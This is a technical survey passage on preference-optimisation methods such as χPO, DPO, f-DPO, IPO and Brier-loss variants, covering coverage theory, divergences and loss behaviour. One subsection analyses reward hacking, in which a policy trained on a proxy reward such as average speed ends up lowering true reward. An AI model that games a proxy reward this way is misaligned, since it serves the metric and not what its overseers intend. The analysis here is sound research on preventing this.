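The chi-squared penalty uses π_ref to measure how well the data cover a response, which is valid only if π_ref generated the data. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) constructs a small problem where the data come from a different distribution and χPO fails. The best response is well represented in the data but rare under π_ref, so χPO penalises it heavily despite its high estimated reward, and instead chooses a worse response that is common under π_ref. DPO also fails in this problem because some responses are poorly covered, but the paper's own method, PEPO, still works. When the data do come from π_ref, both χPO and PEPO outperform DPO in the paper's tests.

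When training on public comparisons, the reference model may not match the source of the responses. Even after the fine-tuning that Rafailov and colleagues recommend, a modest mismatch in each token can become a large one over a whole response. This error can have a large effect on the χPO loss because the link includes the probability ratio itself as well as its logarithm.

### Regret on a regularised objective

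Huang and colleagues measure success by true reward. Other researchers use the regularised objective, J_β(π) = J(π) − β · D(π ‖ π_ref). A policy's regularised regret is J_β(π_β) − J_β(π), where π_β is the policy that maximises J_β. Results on regularised regret look much stronger than those on true reward, and they bear on whether χPO needs the chi-squared term.

The four-response problem shows that the two measures can differ widely. At β = 0.1, χPO's regularised regret is about 0.03, and DPO's, measured with its own KL penalty, is about 0.60. But χPO's policy has an expected reward of only 0.47, while the excellent response has a reward of 1. χPO's regularised regret is small because it is measured against the optimum for the mixed penalty, which would give the excellent response only 3% of the time even with the correct reward.

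Regularised regret can also shrink faster than regret on true reward as data are added. True reward is linear in the policy's probabilities, so an error of size 1/√n in the policy can reduce it by about 1/√n. The regularised objective is curved and is flat to first order at its maximum, so the same error reduces it by only about 1/n. For a fixed β, a learner needs on the order of 1/τ samples to reach a regularised regret of τ, whereas on true reward no method can do better than 1/τ² in general. At τ = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is 100 samples instead of 10,000.

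Zhao and colleagues determine how much coverage these fast rates require. They mainly study a learner that observes a noisy reward for each response, and extend the results to Bradley-Terry comparisons. The table gives the number of samples needed for a regularised regret of τ, leaving out logarithmic factors and the size of the reward class.

| Penalty | Use of the fitted reward | Samples needed |
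|---|---|---|
| KL | as it is | (worst coverage in the problem)/(βτ) |
| KL | lowered where the data are thin | (coverage of π_β)/(βτ) |
| Chi-squared | as it is | 1/(βτ) |

The first row comes from an earlier analysis. The algorithm in the second row fits the reward by least squares, subtracts an uncertainty term from each response's estimate, and computes the usual KL-regularised policy from the lowered rewards. Zhao and colleagues prove that any method for the KL objective needs a number of samples proportional to the target's coverage. Their upper and lower bounds use slightly different measures of coverage and do not match exactly. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026), which deals with the simpler case of one prompt, also describes single-policy coverage as necessary and sufficient.

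The last row has no coverage term. It applies to any penalty whose f is strongly convex, meaning that the second derivative of f stays above some positive number. The second derivative is 1 everywhere for chi-squared and 1 + 1/ρ for the mixed divergence. For KL it is 1/ρ, which approaches zero as the density ratio ρ grows.

The formula for the chi-squared optimum shows why. Where a response has positive probability, that probability is π_ref(y) · (1 + (r(x, y) − λ)/β). With λ held fixed, a reward error of e changes it by e · π_ref(y)/β. If the response is rare in the data, its reward estimate may be poor, but the error can change its probability only slightly. Under KL, the change is proportional to the response's current probability under π, which may be far higher than its probability under π_ref.

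Simulations by Zhao and colleagues agree with this. One used 100 possible actions and three data-collecting policies with different coverage. As the dataset grew, the three policies' regret curves stayed apart under KL but nearly coincided under chi-squared once the dataset was large enough. In a test with handwritten digits, the curves also converged under KL, but needed more data than under chi-squared.

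A rate that does not depend on coverage seems to contradict the earlier conclusion that no offline method can find a good response outside the data. Converting back to true reward resolves this. Since π_β is optimal for J_β, any comparator π* satisfies

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (regularised regret of π̂) + β · D(π* ‖ π_ref).

For chi-squared, the first term is of order 1/(βn) and the second is about β · C/2. With β = 1/√(nC), their sum is of order √(C/n), the same rate as in Huang and colleagues' theorem. The coverage coefficient was missing from the regularised regret only because J_β already penalises the comparator for poor coverage.

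Chi-squared regularisation is sufficient for a single-policy guarantee, but not necessary. A KL penalty also works if the algorithm estimates its own uncertainty and lowers the rewards accordingly. That estimate is difficult for language models. Huang and colleagues say that nobody can faithfully compute the uncertainty term in an earlier method of this kind for a large model, while Zhao and colleagues point to heuristics that approximate theirs. The chi-squared penalty doesn't require this estimate because it needs only the density ratio.

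Using KL without such a correction matters more when the policies can move far from π_ref. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) compares guarantees for a related method under the two penalties. It calls KL strictly suboptimal in the worst case, because KL's guarantee depends on the largest coverage coefficient in the policy class, but says the two divergences are not very different if the class keeps every policy close to π_ref. A developer who trains briefly with a large β may therefore see little benefit from changing the link.

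### Preferences that no reward can explain

All these guarantees assume that preferences come from a reward. When preferences are cyclic, there is no best response, so the goal needs a new definition. A common choice is the minimax winner, the policy that does best against its strongest opponent. For a symmetric cycle of three responses, it gives each one a third of the time, and no opponent beats it more than half the time.

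Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage is no longer enough for this goal. For example, suppose the data contain only responses A and B, equally often, and annotators are indifferent between them. A third response, C, never appears. In one possible world, A beats C 75% of the time and C always beats B, so A is a minimax winner. In the other, A and B are swapped. The winner makes up half of the data in both worlds, so its coverage coefficient is 2. But the two worlds produce identical datasets, so whatever policy the learner returns, some response beats it at least 58% of the time in one of them.

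Under Bradley-Terry, the learner could aim to match A, whose reward relative to B is known. Here a policy must also hold up against every alternative, including one that never appears in the data. Huang and colleagues' theorem uses two such problems, in each of which some minimax winner has density ratios of at most 2. It measures a policy's error by the duality gap, which is zero for a minimax winner and grows with the margin by which the best opponent can beat the policy. For any algorithm and any number of comparisons, the expected duality gap is at least ⅛ in one of the two problems.

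χPO has an iterative version for this setting. It first fits a preference model, which predicts how often one response beats another and need not correspond to any reward. The policy then plays against itself for many rounds. In each round, a response's reward is its predicted performance against a response from the current policy. The algorithm updates the policy by squared-error regression with the χPO link, using pairs freshly sampled from π_ref that need no human labels. The update penalises distance from both the previous policy and π_ref. The final output is an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds.

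The guarantee for this method requires π_ref to cover the strongest challenger to the trained policy, or one nearly as strong, well. This condition is stronger than single-policy coverage but weaker than requiring good coverage of every policy in the class. If the near-best challengers all have a chi-squared divergence of at most C from π_ref, the duality gap shrinks in proportion to C/√n, provided the algorithm also samples enough unlabelled pairs. V_max affects only the part of the error that comes from the unlabelled pairs, so generating more of them can reduce its effect. In the case with responses A, B and C, the condition fails because the strongest challenger may be response C, which π_ref never produces.

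## Other divergences, and other uses of the chi-squared divergence

Chi-squared is one of many divergences that could replace KL in DPO. *Beyond Reverse KL* introduced the general method, which it called f-DPO, in 2023, before χPO. The method uses f′, the derivative of the chosen divergence's function f, as the link and leaves the rest of DPO, including the log-loss, unchanged.

### Links from other divergences

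The recipe requires that f′ be invertible and that it have no value at a density ratio of 0. The second condition comes from the rule that probabilities cannot be negative, which adds a term to the earlier identity for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · f′(ρ*(y)) + Z(x) − a(y), with a(y) ≥ 0 and a(y) · π*(y | x) = 0.

Unlike Z(x), the new term a(y) differs between responses, so it does not cancel in the margin. It is zero for any response that keeps some probability. If f′ has no value at 0, every response keeps some probability, so a(y) is always zero. Pure chi-squared fails this condition, which is why χPO adds KL to it. Total variation, with f(ρ) = ½|ρ − 1|, also fails because its derivative takes only the values ½ and −½, so the link would give ratios of 2 and 2,000 the same value.

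| Penalty | Link, up to a constant | As ρ grows, the link | Gradient factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL plus chi-squared | ρ + log ρ | grows linearly | 1 + ρ |
| Reverse KL | log ρ | grows logarithmically | 1 |
| α-divergence, 0 < α < 1 | (1 − ρ^(−α))/α | levels off at 1/α | ρ^(−α) |
| Forward KL | −1/ρ | levels off at 0 | 1/ρ |
| Jensen-Shannon | log(2ρ/(1 + ρ)) | levels off at log 2 | 1/(1 + ρ) |

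Forward KL swaps the two policies, so it averages −log ρ over the reference policy's responses. Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each policy with an even mixture of the two. The α-divergences run from reverse KL, as α approaches 0, to forward KL at α = 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, reverses this numbering, so the same α can mean a different penalty there.

The last column is ρ · f″(ρ), which multiplies ∇log π in the gradient. At the start of training it is 2 for χPO, ½ for Jensen-Shannon and 1 for the rest. The same β therefore gives different regularisation strengths, and comparing divergences at a single β partly measures this difference.

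Forward KL has the reverse of χPO's numerical problem, since its gradients can become very large when ρ is small. If training makes each token of a 100-token response 10% less likely, ρ falls to about 1/38,000. If the annotator preferred that response, its gradient factor is about 38,000, and that one pair can outweigh the rest of the batch.

### How far a probability can rise or fall

Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and R_max. Density ratios average 1 over the reference policy's responses, so at least one response has a ratio of 1 or less. No other response can beat it by more than R_max in reward, so for every response

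f′(ρ*(y)) ≤ f′(1) + R_max/β.

The faster f′ grows, the lower the upper bound on ρ*, because f′ reaches the right-hand side sooner. If f′ levels off without reaching the right-hand side, there is no upper bound. This happens for forward KL when β is at most R_max, for an α-divergence when β is at most α · R_max, and for Jensen-Shannon when β is at most about 1.44 · R_max. The same argument in reverse gives a lower bound, f′(ρ*(y)) ≥ f′(1) − R_max/β.

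The next table uses R_max = 1 and β = 0.05. The last two columns use the earlier example, in which one response has a fitted reward of 1 and all others have 0. They show that response's probability under the exact optimum when the reference policy produces it once in a million samples or once in a trillion.

| Penalty | Ceiling on ρ | Floor on ρ | One in a million | One in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
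| KL plus chi-squared | 18 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.00002 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Reverse KL | 5 × 10⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.998 | 0.0005 |
| α-divergence, α = ½ | none | 0.008 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Forward KL | none | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Jensen-Shannon | none | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | over 0.9999 | over 0.9999 |

(The ceiling of 18 solves ρ + log ρ = 21 exactly. The simpler formula 1 + R_max/β gives 21.)

With the three bounded links, a response with a mistaken score can dominate the policy however rare the response is. Reverse KL limits this when the response is rare enough. These three penalties therefore give less protection against overoptimisation than reverse KL, and chi-squared gives more.

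Forward KL keeps some variety because every response retains at least 1/21 of its reference probability. The remaining 5% in the example is therefore spread over the reference policy's usual answers. χPO instead preserves variety by limiting how far a probability can rise. At this β, Jensen-Shannon does not usefully limit either a rise or a fall in probability, although the *Hitchhiker's Guide* describes it as a balanced compromise between forward and reverse KL.

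A bounded link also changes what the labels determine. Suppose a pair has a true reward gap of 1 and β = 0.1. If the preferred response is at least as likely as it was under π_ref, forward KL fits the pair when the rejected response's probability has fallen to between 1/11 and 1/10 of its reference value. The margin is almost the same whether the preferred response has become twice or a thousand times as likely. The comparison therefore largely determines how far the rejected response's probability falls, but barely constrains how much the preferred response's probability rises.

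Zhao and colleagues proved coverage-free rates for strongly convex penalties. These rates do not extend to the bounded links, because f″ for those links shrinks to zero even faster than it does for reverse KL. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) analyses RLHF under general f-divergences and notes that earlier theory has mostly dealt with reverse KL.

### Diversity against reward

The usual argument for other divergences concerns diversity. Reverse KL penalises the trained model lightly for dropping responses that the reference policy gives and more for adding ones that it rarely gives, so the model can end up producing only a few kinds of answer (mode-seeking). Forward KL heavily penalises dropping any of the reference policy's responses (mass-covering). Raheja and Pochhi describe the choice of divergence as a trade-off between these two tendencies.

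The 2023 experiments in *Beyond Reverse KL* used small models. The first reused the film-review task from Rafailov and colleagues. Reverse KL gave the lowest entropy and forward KL the highest. As with ordinary DPO, f-DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at a given divergence from the reference policy. PPO did worse partly because it was unstable. The forward KL and Jensen-Shannon penalties vary over a much wider range than the reverse KL penalty, and including them in the reward made it hard for PPO to learn its value function, the network that predicts future reward. Optimising the penalty separately helped.

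The second experiment trained Pythia 2.8B on comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. For each test prompt, the researchers sampled 25 responses at temperature 1. Self-BLEU measures how much the responses overlap in wording, so a lower score means more diversity. Distinct-2 is the share of two-word sequences that are different from one another.

| Penalty | Accuracy | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Distinct-2 |
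|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.19% | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.151 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 66.80% | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.159 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.77% | 12.85 | 0.849 | 0.199 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.72% | 12.90 | 0.841 | 0.206 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.42% | 12.98 | 0.839 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.30% | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.210 |

The two ends of the table show a clear trade-off, with forward KL giving more varied text but accuracy not far above chance. The pattern is less orderly in the middle. All six accuracies are multiples of 1/256, which suggests a test on 256 pairs. If so, reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon differ by one pair, and each accuracy has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

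Accuracy is also a doubtful measure of quality. It is presumably the share of held-out pairs that the implicit reward ranks correctly, which barely tracked win rates in the later summarisation experiments. When GPT-4 compared the models' answers on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, it preferred Jensen-Shannon to reverse KL, although reverse KL had the higher accuracy. It also preferred Jensen-Shannon to the α-divergence, and the α-divergence slightly to forward KL. These judgements are also weak evidence. In one published example, GPT-4 preferred the Jensen-Shannon model's answer, which repeated a sentence about ribosomes over and over, because the PPO model's answer was less accurate.

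Sampling temperature had a larger effect on diversity than the divergence did. For the reverse KL model, distinct-2 rose from 0.06 at temperature 0.6 to 0.15 at 1.0 and 0.66 at 1.4. Switching to forward KL at temperature 1.0 raised it only to 0.21. Jensen-Shannon's small advantage over reverse KL at temperature 1.0 did not hold at the other two temperatures, where its self-BLEU was slightly worse. These results do not settle whether a different penalty is worth using, because that would require comparing quality at equal diversity, with β and temperature tuned for each penalty.

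*Beyond Reverse KL* also relates the penalty to calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. It proves that the expected calibration error, the average mismatch, can grow by at most 2√(2 · D_KL) when training moves a policy by a KL divergence of D_KL. The bound is rarely informative, because it exceeds the maximum possible error of 1 when D_KL is above 0.125. In the Pythia experiments, calibration error rose during training under every penalty, but rose less with a larger β.

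Later work has tried more divergences. *DPO Kernels* (2025) tracks several during training and describes the curves for Rényi and Bhattacharyya as oscillating and those for Wasserstein distance and Jensen-Shannon as smoother. Smooth curves may make training easier to monitor, but they measure distance from the reference policy, not response quality. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends starting with reverse KL, switching to Jensen-Shannon if the model is too conservative, and trying forward KL for creative writing. The Pythia results fit the advice to start with reverse KL, and also the advice on creative writing if the developer can accept weaker answers in exchange for variety.

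### Divergences between other distributions

Papers on preference learning also use divergences to compare distributions other than the trained and reference policies. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) describes a family of methods that measure an f-divergence between preferred and rejected responses. Total variation gives Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from responses individually labelled good or bad, while Jensen-Shannon and KL give two related methods. Total variation works in this family even though it cannot supply a link for f-DPO.

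*Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025), which concerns image generators, compares the trained policy with the optimal one. From that angle DPO minimises a forward KL divergence, and the paper replaces it with reverse KL. This does not contradict the description of DPO's penalty as reverse KL, because the penalty compares the trained policy with π_ref. (Work on noisy labels uses chi-squared in yet another place, to bound errors in the label probabilities.)

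A more basic objection applies to every penalty in the tables above. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*, argue that divergences between token probabilities are a coarse proxy for similar behaviour. "Hi there" and "Good morning to you" share no words but mean nearly the same, while "Hit there" differs from "Hi there" by one letter but means something else. They add a penalty on differences between the internal representations of the trained and reference models, which they estimate by training a second network to tell the representations apart. They report consistent improvements on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of instruction following. However, their penalty uses the representations of responses in the dataset, so it does not directly measure what the trained model generates on its own, and it could miss a policy that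 moves probability to unseen responses.

### Chi-squared penalties in reinforcement learning

Huang and colleagues' χ²-RLHF applies the chi-squared penalty explicitly during reinforcement learning. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) arrived at a similar penalty in *Correlated Proxies* from a different problem, in which the learner optimises a misspecified proxy reward that collecting more samples would not correct.

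They call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy that earns less true reward than the base policy. In their traffic simulator, for example, the proxy is average speed and the true reward is minus the total commuting time. These are correlated under ordinary human driving, but may not be under a policy trained to maximise speed.

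A short argument shows why chi-squared suits this definition. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, and let c be their correlation. The proxy then equals c times the true reward plus √(1 − c²) times an error that is uncorrelated with the true reward. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, moving to another policy can shift the average error by at most √(2 · D_χ²). So

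gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy − √(1 − c²) · √(2 · D_χ²))/c.

Suppose c = 0.8 and training raises the proxy by 1.5 standard deviations. If the new policy has a coverage coefficient of 5 relative to the base policy, the true reward has risen by at least 0.375 standard deviations. At a coefficient of 26, the lower bound is about −1.9 standard deviations, so the true reward may have fallen. A better proxy needs a weaker penalty, as Laidlaw and colleagues conclude from their theorem.

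The divergence here is between occupancy measures, which record how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there. RLHF usually penalises differences between action probabilities instead. For an agent that acts repeatedly, the two can be very different. A slight bias in a car's steering barely changes any single action, but within seconds it can put the car somewhere the base policy never goes. If an episode consists of one prompt and one complete response, the distinction disappears and the density ratio is ρ.

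Laidlaw and colleagues tested both choices in traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and RLHF, using a separate network to estimate the occupancy divergences. Penalising occupancy measures improved true reward in all four environments, while the action-based penalty was hard to tune in some of them. Chi-squared often earned more true reward than KL and tended to be less sensitive to the penalty's strength. These results are useful empirical evidence for chi-squared, but they support switching to occupancy measures more firmly than switching divergence. They also come from online training, so they provide little evidence about whether χPO's offline loss works as well.

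### Choosing among samples

A developer can also improve responses without training the policy. Best-of-N draws N responses from π_ref and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. Its coverage coefficient is at most N. If the reward model has root-mean-square error ε, the earlier bound therefore allows an error of up to √N · ε in the chosen response's score.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that losses of this order do occur. Its construction has a bad response that π_ref gives with probability at least 3/N, so the N samples include it more than 95% of the time. Because the response is rare, the reward model can overrate it by roughly √(N/3) · ε and still have an average error of ε. Best-of-N then loses at least

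(1 − e^(−3)) · √(N/32) · ε.

With ε = 0.05, this is 0.04 at N = 25 and 0.17 at N = 400. The result implies that a reward model with a small average error does not make a large N safe. It does not imply that more samples are always harmful, because the problem changes with N.

A chi-squared penalty can be applied to the samples themselves. Instead of always returning the highest scorer, choose sample i with probability

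w_i = (1/N) · max(0, 1 + (r̂_i − λ)/β),

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the earlier formula for the chi-squared optimum, with the N samples in place of all possible responses. There is no need to add KL, because the reward model supplies the scores and nobody has to recover them from the policy.

Suppose one of 100 samples is mistakenly scored 1 and the rest score 0. Best-of-N always returns the mistake. With β = 0.05, the penalised rule returns it 21% of the time, or 0.2% of the time if it is one of 10,000 samples. With a KL penalty and the same β, the rule would return it almost always in both cases. As with χPO, the penalty limits a rare response just as much when it deserves its high score.

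### Preferences with ratings

Some datasets record how good each response is as well as which one won. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* uses the gap between the two ratings to shift DPO's margin. The loss on each pair becomes

−log σ(β · φ(ρ(y⁺)) − β · φ(ρ(y⁻)) − (β/β₁) · g),

where g is the preferred response's rating minus the rejected one's, and a smaller β₁ puts more trust in the ratings. With β = β₁ and a rating gap of 2, an implicit margin of 2 counts as no margin at all, so the policy has to separate the responses further. If the two ratings are equal, the loss is DPO's.

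The basic method, RDPO, uses the logarithmic link. A second version uses φ(ρ) = γρ + log ρ, where γ sets the weight of the chi-squared term. As in χPO, this term turns an all-policy guarantee into a single-policy one if the responses came from π_ref, and the recommended γ depends on the target policy's coverage. Both theorems measure regret on the KL-regularised objective.

With ratings, the error in the bound is the smaller of the error from learning by comparisons alone and the error in the ratings. Only the first grows exponentially with R_max, as χPO's bound does, so accurate ratings can avoid this growth in a way that changing the divergence cannot.

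In practice, the researchers found that the chi-squared term could make training numerically unstable, and their main tests, on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, used the KL versions. RDPO had the highest win rate in three of six combinations of model and benchmark, which is evidence for using ratings but not for adding the chi-squared term. For Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the researchers also improved results by penalising implicit reward differences outside the range from −R_max to R_max. This penalty discourages large margins directly, without changing the link function.

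## Log-loss and squared-error losses on preference pairs

Most DPO variants with other divergences change the link and keep the log-loss, whereas IPO keeps the link and replaces the log-loss with a squared-error loss. The outer loss depends on the policy only through the margin m, so its slope at m determines how strongly a pair influences the policy update.

### Four losses and their slopes

In the table, p = σ(m) as before, and the last column is minus the derivative of the loss with respect to m. A positive value widens the margin and a negative one narrows it.

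| Loss | Formula | Push on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Log-loss (DPO, χPO) | −log σ(m) | 1 − p |
| Squared error on the margin (IPO) | (m − ½)² | 1 − 2m |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − m) | 1 below m = 1, then 0 |
| Brier (SquareχPO) | (1 − p)² | 2p(1 − p)² |

The ½ in IPO's loss comes from using each pair twice. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues fit the margin m to a label that is 1 when the preferred response is listed first and 0 when it is listed second. Swapping the responses only changes the sign of m, so the two squared errors are (m − 1)² and m², and their sum is 2(m − ½)² + ½.

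Papers scale this loss differently. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, puts β inside the margin, as in the table. The original algorithm fits the unscaled gap between the log-ratios to 1/(2β) and multiplies the squared error by β. Both versions have the same minimum, but at β = 0.1 the original's gradients are ten times as large, so a learning rate tuned for one will not suit the other.

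The hinge loss in the table is also simplified. *SLiC-HF* (2023), which introduced the method for human preferences, uses an adjustable target margin and adds a cross-entropy term that keeps the model close to its fine-tuned starting point. It compares the responses' log-probabilities without subtracting their log-probabilities under π_ref. Later studies often apply the hinge to DPO's log-ratios and omit the cross-entropy term.

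*Generalized Preference Optimization* calls the Brier loss the Savage loss and writes it as 1/(1 + e^m)², which equals (1 − σ(m))². The paper lists it among convex losses, but it is convex only where p = σ(m) is above ⅓. Below that, its slope flattens as the error grows.

### A confidently wrong pair

Suppose the model gives the observed label a probability of 0.01, which corresponds to a margin of −4.6. The log-loss is 4.6, and its gradient with respect to the margin has magnitude 0.99, close to the maximum of 1. The Brier loss is 0.98, also close to its maximum, but its gradient has magnitude of only about 0.02.

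| Probability of the observed label | Log-loss | Brier | Hinge | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 1 | 10.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 1 | 5.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0 | −3.4 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0 | −8.2 |

The Brier push is the log-loss push multiplied by 2p(1 − p). This factor is largest at p = ½ and shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1, so the Brier loss gives relatively more weight than log-loss to pairs where the model is uncertain. Near a margin of zero, the Brier loss equals half the log-loss plus a constant, to second order. Early in training, the two therefore differ mainly by a factor of two in the learning rate.

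Whether the Brier loss's small gradient at p = 0.01 is good depends on whether the model or the label is wrong. If the model is wrong, the Brier loss is slow to correct it. Under gradient descent on the margin alone, with small steps, bringing the margin from −4.6 (p = 0.01) back to 0 takes about ten times as long as with log-loss. Starting from p = 0.001, it takes about 65 times as long.

The Brier loss is slow to correct pairs whose labelled preference the model considers unlikely, which is an advantage when the label is wrong. Let p be the probability the model assigns to the labelled preference. Under log-loss, one mislabelled pair at p = 0.01 has about the same gradient with respect to the logit as two pairs at p = ½ combined. Under the Brier loss, about 13 such mislabelled pairs together match the gradient of one pair at p = ½.

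IPO's squared error behaves in the opposite way to the Brier loss, although both are squared errors. Its gradient grows without limit as the margin becomes more negative, so a confidently contradicted label has about ten times the influence it has under log-loss. *Mind the Gap* (2026) treats fast growth as desirable. Its theoretical ranking puts a cubic hinge first, then IPO and the squared hinge, then log-loss. The Brier loss, which never exceeds 1, would presumably come last. Fast growth helps when badly ranked pairs are the model's mistakes, but it also amplifies the effect of annotators' mistakes.

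IPO also pulls back pairs that have passed its target. *Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power* (2026) compares similar losses for classifiers that must rank positive examples above negative ones. Of the five losses compared, only the squared hinge has a gradient that grows in proportion to the error and is zero once a pair reaches the target. Pulling back a correctly ranked pair has little use in a pure ranking task, but in preference optimisation it keeps the policy near π_ref, so the squared hinge gives up some of IPO's regularisation.

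### What each loss estimates

Suppose annotators prefer y to y′ with probability η, and let m be the margin of y over y′. With unlimited labels, the loss on this pair averages to

η · ℓ(m) + (1 − η) · ℓ(−m),

where ℓ is the outer loss. For log-loss, the derivative of this average is σ(m) − η, which is zero only when the predicted probability is correct. For the Brier loss, the average works out as

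(σ(m) − η)² + η(1 − η),

which is also smallest when σ(m) = η. Statisticians call such losses proper scoring rules, because a forecaster who wants the lowest expected loss should report the true probability. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed his score in 1950 for grading weather forecasts.

Minimising a proper loss recovers the probability of the *recorded* label. If annotators or data processing flip some labels at random, the probabilities fitted with either loss converge to the label frequencies after flipping. The Brier loss's tolerance of wrong labels therefore matters when data are limited, or when one model cannot fit every pair exactly.

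The two losses also penalise errors differently away from the optimum. Predicting 0.999999 when the true probability is 0.99 increases the expected log-loss about 400 times as much as predicting 0.51 when the true probability is 0.5. The two errors increase the Brier loss by almost the same amount. But the first error changes the reward gap from 4.6 to 13.8, and the trained policy depends on reward gaps. With a finite dataset, minimising the Brier loss therefore gives less precise estimates of strong preferences.

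IPO uses squared error on the margin, and for one pair in isolation its average loss is smallest at m = η − ½. The hinge loss is smallest at m = 1 whenever η is above ½, so its best margin depends on which response annotators prefer but not on how strongly they prefer it. The table gives the best margin for several values of η.

| Annotators who prefer y | Log-loss and Brier | IPO | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
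| 51% | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 73% | 1.0 | 0.23 | 1 |
| 95% | 2.9 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.5 | 1 or more |

A policy cannot usually fit every pair separately, because each response has only one implicit reward. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that when both responses in every pair come independently from the same distribution μ, IPO's implicit reward for y is its average win rate against responses from μ, up to a constant. This result does not require a Bradley-Terry assumption. IPO's target policy maximises this win rate minus the usual KL penalty.

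A drawback of IPO is that its rewards depend on the rest of the dataset. For example, two responses with Bradley-Terry rewards of 3 and 5 win 95.3% and 99.3% of the time against responses with a reward of 0, so IPO's margin between them is 0.04. Against responses with a reward of 4, they win 27% and 73% of the time, and the margin is 0.46. Log-loss would give a margin of 2 in both cases.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues see the compression of strong preferences as an advantage. On the log-odds scale that DPO uses, raising a response's win rate from 99% to 99.9% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 91%, which may not be what a developer wants.

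They also report an example in which DPO and IPO choose different responses. Response A beats one rival 99% of the time but loses to two others 75% of the time, while response B beats every rival 75% of the time. DPO favours A and IPO favours B. If every pair appears equally often, the preference probabilities they print do not explain this difference, because an unrestricted Bradley-Terry fit then ranks responses by their total wins, just as IPO does. The choice of loss would then change the spacing between responses but not their order. If some pairs are compared more often than others, the order could change too.

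Log-loss has its own problem when preferences do not come from a reward. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) separates the true log-odds into a part that score differences can represent and a remainder that they cannot. It measures the remainder by adding up the log-odds around triangles of responses. In the earlier cycle of three responses, where each beats the next 70% of the time, every log-odds is 0.85 and the sum is 2.5, whereas score differences would always sum to 0. Under some boundedness conditions, a nonzero remainder keeps the log-loss above its minimum however large the model and dataset are. In this cycle, with equal numbers of comparisons, the best scores predict ½ for every pair, which puts log-loss 0.08 above its minimum and Brier loss 0.04 above its own.

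### When the labels always agree

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' main objection to DPO concerns the infinite entry in the table above. If every annotator prefers y to y′, the log-loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so the best policy gives y′ a probability of zero. This is true for any β, because no finite gap between the log-ratios minimises the loss.

Labels can be unanimous even when the underlying preference is moderate. If 80% of annotators prefer y, three independent labels still agree about 52% of the time, and a pair with only one label is always unanimous. Many responses in a real dataset appear in only one comparison, so a flexible enough model could lower the loss by driving the probability of every rejected response towards zero. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that two-stage RLHF is less affected because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores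 finite.

Under plain gradient descent, the margin grows slowly because the gradient factor 1 − p shrinks as the margin increases. If gradient descent acts on a single margin, reaching 10 takes about 145 times as long as reaching 5. Adam, a common optimiser, largely removes this slowdown because it rescales gradients much as RMSprop does.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues ran Adam for 18,000 steps on a problem with three responses, a uniform reference policy and one comparison of each pair: a beat b, b beat c and a beat c. DPO's policy converged to always answering a at every β they tried. IPO's optimum can be computed exactly. With β = 1, the target for each margin is ½, but the three margins cannot all equal ½ because the margin between a and c is the sum of the other two. The least-squares compromise is ⅓ for a over b, ⅓ for b over c and ⅔ for a over c, which gives a, b and c probabilities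 of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23. With β = 0.1, a's probability rises to 0.96, so β again controls how far the policy moves from the reference.

The Brier loss, (1 − σ(m))², has the same problem, because it also falls towards zero as m grows and has no minimum at any finite m when the labels always agree. Its gradient shrinks faster, roughly as 2e^(−2m) instead of e^(−m), so the margin grows more slowly but still without limit. In the simple gradient-descent calculation, reaching a margin of 5 takes about 150 units of time under log-loss and 5,700 under the Brier loss. *Generalized Preference Optimization* repeated the three-response experiment with six losses. At β = 1, log-loss, exponential loss and the Brier loss all converged to the deterministic policy, while the hinge, squared and squared-hinge losses stayed closer to π_ref.

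Clipping the margin at 2R_max, as χPO does, solves this problem for either loss, because a pair contributes no gradient once its margin reaches the limit. With R_max = 1 and DPO's link, the log-ratio gap at the limit is 20 for β = 0.1 and 2 for β = 1, so the gap depends on β again. Clipping only large positive margins would be enough, and would avoid χPO's zero gradients on badly misranked pairs.

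A clipped loss has zero gradient once a pair's margin passes the limit, so it does not reverse updates from other pairs that carry the margin past that point. IPO's loss would reverse them, but it acts only on margins between responses in the dataset and does not prevent the drift to unseen responses described earlier.

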